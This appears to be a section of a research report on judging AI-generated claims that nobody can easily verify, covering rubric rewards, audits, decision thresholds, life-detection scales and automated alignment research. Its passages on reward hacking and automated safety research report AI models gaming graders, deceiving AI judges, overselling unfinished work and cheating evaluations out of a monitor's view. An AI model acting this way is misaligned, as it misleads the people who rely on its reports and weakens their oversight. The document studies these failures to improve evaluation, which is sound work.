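When nobody can check an answer automatically, developers often give an AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn points. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that rubrics consistently work better than asking the judge for one overall score.

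Rewarding a model for meeting rubrics it cannot see can improve its research plans. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model this way, using goals and rubrics from published papers. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons, but the trained model's plans won only 44% of comparisons on clarity and 36% on feasibility.

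Goel and colleagues used a copy of the original model as the judge during training. After about 120 steps, the scores it gave kept rising, but those from a stronger judge stopped keeping pace, and the plans were filling up with superfluous detail. They therefore used the version from step 100. They had also limited plans to 750 words because the plans had grown much longer in early experiments.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used medical and scientific questions to separate two causes of this problem. The first is a weak judge. They had three stronger models check whether answers really met the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. With a weak judge in medicine, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15%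 and 21%.

The other cause is an incomplete rubric. In medicine, when the three stronger models applied the rubric, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of questions. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% penalised errors and other faults. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but not every way it might be wrong.

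These comparisons use stronger models as the standard, but stronger models can also be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models with judges that had learned to imitate a much larger one. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the trained models also scored very well with the larger judge. One beat several leading models on a public writing benchmark scored by another AI model. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models had learned to deceive the judges. A second judge can reveal a problem, as it did for Goel and colleagues, but its approval doesn't rule one out.

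AI reviewers of scientific papers can also respond to wording. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a single automated rewrite of 60 conference papers raised more scores than it lowered for every AI reviewer tested. But in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues made 4,200 versions of 120 papers without changing the scientific content, and found that low scores tended to rise and high ones to fall. Noise in the scores would produce some of that pattern even if a reviewer scored the same unchanged paper twice. In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues found that AI reviewers often accepted fabricated papers, even after noting concerns about their integrity.

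### Whether newer models still do it

AI models do make false claims about their work, though the kinds that are easy to measure are becoming less common. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than earlier models did. In those cases, a tester can check whether the model finished.

Evidence from harder tasks is less favourable. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large tasks that were difficult to check. The models often oversold incomplete work, and their reports sometimes convinced AI reviewers, occasionally even those told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Runs that cheated could look better while achieving less. The researcher attributes this mainly to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in training.

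This is one researcher's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced. The researcher gave a 70% chance that the specific problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is almost as hard as doing the work, as is the case for many discovery claims.

MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (September 2026) reports that agents still often cheat and explicitly reason about fooling the grader. *Why do models task game* describes experiments on agents that pass off unfinished work as complete. One of them, DeepSeek v4 Pro, had beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability that affected how often it did this. The experiments don't show how much of this behaviour such beliefs explain, but they suggest that agents that behave well when their work is checked may not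 do so when nobody can check their claims.

### When a clear argument is evidence of truth

A convincing argument is not always a reason for suspicion, because a true claim is often easier to argue for. The evidence fits together, and the author doesn't have to work around awkward facts. If 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones come with a clear argument, then a clear argument has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the claim.

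The selection example assumed that truth and persuasiveness were unrelated. If their correlation is 0.5 instead, selecting the best of 100 outputs gains 1.9 points of truth on average rather than 1.1. In the repaired version of the 2024 experiment, training a model to score higher with the reward model also made its answers more accurate.

Keeping persuasion from being rewarded works best when the judge can compare the argument with the evidence. In the debate experiments described earlier, even one-sided arguments with verified quotations helped human judges, but making those arguments more persuasive reduced AI judges' accuracy.

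How strongly a clear argument supports a claim also depends on how the argument was produced. If developers reward clear arguments until 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones have them, the likelihood ratio drops from 3 to about 1.06. A clear argument from a scientist who has never met the judge can therefore be better evidence than an equally clear one from a system trained on thousands of similar judgments.

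### Changing what earns the reward

One remedy is to reward only the parts of a claim that someone has checked, such as an analysis that reproduces or a citation that supports its sentence. But the system then has no incentive to get the interpretation right, where Kosmos made the most errors, and it may pad its reports with true but trivial statements. Rewarding only statements that the conclusion depends on, and deducting points for false ones, reduces the padding but takes more of the checker's time.

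Another way to keep persuasion from being rewarded is to hide style and authorship from the judge. A separate model can rewrite every claim in the same plain format, giving the data, the analysis, the size of the effect and the known weaknesses. If this halves the influence of presentation, it has the same effect as using the better judge in the selection example. But the rewriter may drop an important qualification or add its own bias. Li and colleagues found that the effect of rewriting depended strongly on which model did it. The evaluator should therefore compare a sample of the rewritten claims with the originals.

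Hiding the author also hides useful information, since a system whose past claims were true 10% of the time deserves more trust than one with a record of 1%. The evaluator can consider that record after the judge has assessed the evidence.

Developers can also have a system report a probability and reward it under a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known, so that impressing a judge doesn't increase its reward. This delays the reward, and a thirty-year dementia trial would outlast any model that predicted its result. In practice, developers would have to train on claims that can be checked quickly and hope that the system is also honest about the others.

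Giving credit for abstaining addresses a different fault, the incentive to guess. If a system earns a point for each correct answer and loses nothing for a wrong one, it should always guess. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, describes a score that subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones and counts "uncertain" as zero. Under this score, a system should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. If "uncertain" earned 0.2 points, the threshold would rise to 60%.

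Giving too much credit for answering "uncertain" leaves little reward for discovery. If 10 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and a correct identification earns 1 point while "uncertain" earns 0.2, a system that answers "uncertain" to everything scores 200. A system that identifies all 10 true hypotheses and answers "uncertain" to the rest scores only 208. When true claims are rare, a correct discovery has to earn far more than an abstention. The evaluator also has to know which answers were wrong. If a judge's opinion decides that, the system can still raise its score by persuading the judge.

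### Auditing at random

The spot checks described earlier reward careful work. An evaluator can also use random audits to penalise false claims. Suppose the evaluator audits 5% of claims. A false claim that escapes the audit earns a gain G, and one that the audit catches costs a penalty L. On average, a false claim then earns:

0.95G − 0.05L

This is negative only if L is more than 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 times G.

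That penalty deters only claims the system knows to be false. At exactly 19 times the gain, a false claim breaks even and a true one makes a profit, so a claim with a 1% chance of being true is still worth making. To discourage claims that the system thinks have a probability below t, with a for the share of claims audited, the penalty must satisfy:

L ÷ G ≥ 1 ÷ [a(1 − t)] − 1

| Share of claims audited | Break-even penalty for a claim known to be false | To discourage claims below 50% | To discourage claims below 90% |
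|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 × gain | 199 × gain | 999 × gain |
| 5% | 19 × gain | 39 × gain | 199 × gain |
| 20% | 4 × gain | 9 × gain | 49 × gain |

These figures assume that audits are always right. An audit that catches only half of the false claims has the same effect as auditing half as many, so at a 5% audit rate the break-even penalty rises from 19 to 39 times the gain. Audits that wrongly condemn true claims are also a problem when penalties are large. With a 5% audit rate and a penalty of 199 times the gain, condemning 10% of audited true claims would reduce the average profit from a true claim to zero, so even a system that was certain of its discovery would have no reason to report it.

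Large, rare penalties are also hard to learn from. Goel and colleagues trained their model by comparing answers in groups of eight. If an evaluator audited a random 5% of such answers, about two-thirds of the groups would contain no audited answer, and in those groups the model would learn only from the judge's approval. Auditing more often gives a steadier signal, but at $100,000 per experiment, auditing even 5% of 1,000 claims costs $5 million.

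The evaluator should choose which claims to audit after the system has submitted them, so that the system can't work carefully only on the claims it knows will be audited. The audit must also be a better test than the original judgment. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model's answers may miss the problem, because they can be misled too. Rerunning an analysis or repeating an experiment is much safer than asking another person to read the same report.

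Auditing works only where the auditor can find out whether a claim is true. If the claim is about how life on Earth began, the auditor can only add another opinion, and penalties based on that opinion would reward whatever persuades the auditor. It is safer not to reward a system at all for getting such claims accepted, even though the system then has less reason to work on them.

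## Deciding what to do with a claim that stays unverified

People often have to decide whether to act on a claim before anyone can verify it. How probable the claim has to be depends on what they plan to do. With only weak evidence, a cardiologist could reasonably look for the link between SOD2 and heart scarring in another group of patients, but would need far better evidence before giving anyone a drug that raises SOD2.

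### How probable a claim has to be

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, G the net gain from acting on it if it is true, and L the loss from acting on it if it is false. If doing nothing counts as zero, acting gains pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when:

p > L ÷ (L + G)

Suppose running a test gains a net 50 units if the claim is true and loses 1 unit if it is false. The test is worth running when p is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. A treatment that would do 10 units of good if the claim is true and 100 units of harm if it is false is worth giving only when p is above 100 ÷ 110, or about 91%. The threshold for publishing usually falls between these two, and the table's figures for publishing are invented. The last column shows how strong the evidence must be for a claim that starts at the 1% base rate from the earlier example.

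| Act | Loss if false | Gain if true | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a test | 1 | 50 | 2% | 2 |
| Publish as a finding | 10 | 10 | 50% | 99 |
| Use the treatment | 100 | 10 | 91% | 990 |

A pass on the looser test from that example, with a likelihood ratio of 6, therefore justifies a follow-up test but not publication as a finding. A pass on the stricter test, with a ratio of 600, would justify publication, but the claim's probability would be 86%, still too low for the treatment. Labelling a published claim as unverified lowers the threshold for publishing because fewer readers will rely on it. If the label cut the loss from 10 to 1 and the gain from 10 to 5, the threshold would drop from 50% to 17%.

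The 2% threshold applies only if the follow-up test always finds a true effect. If the test finds one only 60% of the time, the average gain when the claim is true falls from 50 to 0.6 × 51 − 1 = 29.6, and the threshold rises to 3.3%.

The 91% figure assumes that nobody can test the treatment first. If a trial costing 1 could settle the question, running it would be the best choice at any probability between 10% and 99%. Below 10%, the treatment's expected benefit is less than the cost of the trial, and above 99%, the expected harm that the trial would prevent is less than that cost. If waiting for the trial halved the treatment's benefit, the range would be 20% to 94%.

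Often nobody can estimate p as a single number. Gillen, in *Ascertaining the Uncertainty in Astrobiology*, argues that unknown probabilities limit calculations like these but don't make decisions impossible. A range may be enough to decide. If the evaluator can say only that a claim has a 5% to 40% chance of being true, the test in the table is worth running, but the treatment is not worth using. A more precise estimate would help only if the range included the threshold.

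### Spending scarce verification

Zitnik and colleagues point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) that even a slow and expensive biomedical test gives only part of the answer. A laboratory therefore has to choose its tests carefully. If an AI system has produced 1,000 accepted claims and the laboratory can afford 50 experiments, the laboratory might use 40 to estimate how many of the claims are wrong and 10 to check the most consequential ones.

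To estimate the failure rate, the laboratory picks 40 claims at random and tries to replicate them. If 10 fail, the estimate for the whole set is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 41%. Between about 120 and 400 of the other 960 claims would probably fail too. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many replications.

A failed replication doesn't always mean that the claim is false. If a replication has power r and false positive rate f, the share of claims that are true is:

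(share that replicate − f) ÷ (r − f)

With a false positive rate of 5%, a replication rate of 75% implies that about 22% of the claims are false if the replications have a power of 95%, but only about 7% if they have a power of 80%. The laboratory therefore needs to know the power of its replications before it concludes from the 10 failures that the system is unreliable.

For the other 10 experiments, the laboratory can rank claims by the loss a test should prevent, which is the probability that the claim is false times the loss from relying on it. A claim with a 10% chance of being false and a possible loss of 1,000 scores 100. A claim with a 60% chance of being false and a possible loss of 20 scores 12. If the tests cost the same, the laboratory should test the first claim first, even though it is more believable. It shouldn't use these results to estimate the failure rate, because it didn't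 choose these claims at random.

A failure rate from a random sample describes a typical claim, so it can greatly understate the chance that the most surprising claim is false. Suppose a typical claim has a one in five chance of being true before anyone examines it, then passes checks with a combined likelihood ratio of 12. Its odds rise from 1:4 to 12:4, so 25% of such claims are false. A claim that started at one in a thousand and passed the same checks has odds of only 12:999, or about a 1% chance of being true, not the 75% you would get by applying the 25% failure rate.

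The random sample probably wouldn't reveal the problem. If 5% of the claims are that surprising, a sample of 40 will contain two of them on average, and none 13% of the time. The laboratory could draw a separate random sample from the surprising claims, but a claim unlike all the others, which is often the one people most want to publish, needs its own test.

### Grading a claim that nobody can settle

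The search for life beyond Earth has produced many claims that nobody could settle quickly. In 1996, researchers reported evidence of ancient microbes in ALH84001, a Martian meteorite found in Antarctica. They acknowledged that each feature could have arisen without life, but argued that together the features pointed to life. Other scientists then worked out how all the features could have formed without life, and most now think they did.

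Green, Hoehler and colleagues (2021), in *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth*, blame part of the damage on a yes-or-no way of reporting, which made useful work look like a refuted claim. They proposed a seven-level scale as a starting point for discussion, the Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale. A claim can move down the scale as well as up. The right-hand column is a possible adaptation to the SOD2 claim:

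| Level | Search for life | SOD2 claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect a possible signal | An analysis links high SOD2 to less scarring |
| 2 | Rule out contamination | Checkers rule out faulty records and code |
| 3 | Show that life is possible there | SOD2 could plausibly act on scarring in human hearts |
| 4 | Rule out known non-biological causes | Known rival explanations, such as age, fail |
| 5 | Find another, independent signal | Gene variants that raise SOD2 also go with less scarring |
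| 6 | Rule out explanations proposed since the report | Explanations suggested by critics fail |
| 7 | Confirm with independent follow-up | A trial that raises SOD2 finds less scarring |

Green and colleagues suggest that the meteorite report reached level 3.

A more recent case shows how long a claim can stay near the bottom of the scale. In July 2024, NASA's Perseverance rover found a spotted Martian rock nicknamed Cheyava Falls. NASA (2025) announced that the spots contain two iron-rich minerals that microbes can help produce on Earth. The minerals can also form without life, through sustained heat, acidic conditions or reactions involving organic compounds. The rock shows no sign of heat or acid, but nobody knows whether its organic compounds could have driven the reactions at low temperatures. According to IFLScience's *Exciting Martian Mudstone Has Features That Might Be Considered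 Biosignatures*, the finding is still on the first steps.

Green and colleagues predicted that the rover's own instruments could take a claim to level 3, and that laboratories on Earth could take it to level 6 or higher. But bringing the samples back would have cost $11 billion and taken until about 2040, according to Semafor's *NASA won’t bring back Mars sample* (2026). In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a spending package that effectively cancelled the mission, as Scientific American's *Mars sample that may contain evidence of life might never come home* reports. If the claim had a 10% chance of being true and confirming it were the mission's only benefit, the confirmation would have to be worth at least $110 billion to justify the cost. But the mission would have other benefits, because geologists would learn from the 27 rock cores the rover has collected even if none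 contained signs of life.

### Objections to the scale

The main objection concerns level 4, which requires ruling out every known alternative. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues point out in *Confidence of Life Detection* that a claim at this level can deserve very high or very low confidence, depending on whether scientists have searched for alternatives for decades or have barely started. They think research on how non-living processes imitate life is still at an early stage, and they give several examples of explanations that nobody thought of in time. In 1957, an astronomer called plant life on Mars "extremely likely" because of a pattern in the planet's light. The pattern turned out to come from deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in Earth's atmosphere.

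Likelihood ratios also have this problem, because nobody can estimate them without some idea of what else could have produced the evidence. Vickers and colleagues would instead adopt the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's terms, which combine the strength of the evidence with the extent of agreement among experts. Soon after a discovery, experts have not had time to reach agreement, so the right answer may be that it is too early to say.

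That approach is sensible for one famous rock. It would help less with 1,000 claims from an AI system, because no community of experts will ever discuss most of them. They would all remain "too early to say", and the evaluator would still have to choose which to test. Agreement among AI models could not replace expert discussion, since models share many of their errors.

Other objections concern how people read a grade. *Life on the Edge* (2025) warns that a lay reader may mistake confidence that a signal is real for confidence that life produced it. The National Academies' *Communication of a Life Detection Result* (2022) reviews a related framework built on five questions. It considers such frameworks useful but notes that a claim could stay at one stage for years while real progress goes unreported. It also says that nobody should be required to use one. *When Should Science Act on an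 Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) says that scores on a scale for objects passing through the solar system can help to organise a response but do not measure the probability that an object is artificial.

Given these objections, a level is better used as a record of which checks a claim has passed than as a probability. To decide what to do, the evaluator still needs a probability, or a range of probabilities, to compare with the threshold for the action being considered.

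### What to put in a report

Green and colleagues want every report of possible life to cover the quality of the measurements, contamination, non-biological sources, the fit with the environment and any independent evidence. They consider it just as important to state what the measurements cannot determine. A report on the SOD2 claim could follow the same principle, as in this example with invented figures:

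| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In one dataset, patients with more SOD2 had less heart scarring. This may mean that SOD2 reduces scarring. |
| Checked | A second team reran the code and got the same result. The link remained among patients of similar age. |
| Search | The agent tried 60 analyses, and 4 gave a significant result. The log contains all 60. |
| Not checked | Nobody has looked for the link in other patients, allowed for the drugs they took, or tested whether raising SOD2 changes scarring. |
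| Probability | 3% to 10%, based on earlier claims of this kind from the same system |
| Would overturn it | No link in a second group of patients, in a study with 90% power |
| Use | Enough to justify that study, but not to change anyone's treatment |

The entry on what would overturn the claim needs to be specific, because "further research" doesn't identify any result that would count against it. The entry on use keeps readers from relying on a claim that is only good enough to test. The report should also give a date or event that will prompt its revision, since people tend to keep using old grades after the evidence no longer supports them.

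The headline message has to match the details. NASA's announcement listed the remaining non-biological explanations and quoted the project scientist as saying "we cannot rule them out". But it also quoted the agency's acting head calling the finding "the closest we have ever come to discovering life on Mars", and many readers will remember only that quote.

### When AI systems study whether AI is safe

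Relying on a false claim could do especially serious harm when the claim is that an AI system is safe. Developers hope AI agents will do much of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan based partly on 2025 proposals by Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer. Each generation of agents would help produce evidence that the next one isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. People would use that evidence to decide whether to deploy the next generation.

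Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this plan could fail even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm, so they measure substitutes, such as honesty in tests. Someone must then judge what the results imply about a more capable model. People are unreliable at such judgments, and agents trained on their approval will tend to make the errors that people miss. Later results expose mistakes in most sciences, but here the result that exposes a mistake could be a catastrophe.

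They also worry that people will treat related pieces of evidence as independent. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one, and the chance that the model was scheming was 20% before these results. If the papers are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to 0.02%. But suppose all ten depend on one assumption about how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If a scheming model would produce the same results as a safe one when the assumption is wrong, the combined ratio can't exceed 10, however many papers there are, and the chance of scheming is still about 2.5%.

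That difference could change the decision. If the harm from deploying a scheming model would be 1,000 times the benefit of deploying a safe one, deployment is justified only if the model has at least a 99.9% chance of being safe. Someone who treated the papers as independent would put that chance at 99.98% and deploy the model, while someone who allowed for the shared assumption would put it at 97.5% and wait.

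*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives evidence that some of the work can be checked. In the study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents wrote up each method before seeing its results. Another model checked the code for rule-breaking, and a separate program scored the trained model on tests whose questions the agents never saw.

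For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a test the agents didn't know about. The methods selected for final testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always helped in conversations where an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. Those conversations are the best evidence, because nobody had used them to choose the methods. But optimising for only one test gave a result that didn't generalise.

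For seven of the faults, the agents' best method also beat the best idea from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was the one with the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result, but these are only the cases the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one could manipulate the evaluation.

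The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can measure, and, citing Bowkis and colleagues, they warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Their evidence is good enough to justify trying an agent's training method on a new model and testing the result, since a failed method mostly wastes some computing time. It gives much less support to a claim that the new model is safe, because that depends on whether the tests cover the faults that matter.

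An optimist could reply that much alignment research consists of measurable tasks like these, and that agents would free people to focus on the rest. In an early experiment, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training, that version scored 65% in the auditor's conversations, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but this time the agents had used those conversations to choose their data, so the score is weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

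*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that every safety result remain provisional until other teams have tried to break it. To measure how many errors such teams would catch, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a body of research while another, with help from AI agents, tries to find them.

The deployment example shows how good the reviewers would have to be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a safety assessment contains an error that hides a scheming model. If reviewers who catch 90% of such errors find none, the chance that the assessment contains one is still 2.4%. To bring that down to 0.1%, reviewers could miss no more than about 0.4% of errors. To show that they are that reliable, they would have to catch about 750 hidden errors in a row.
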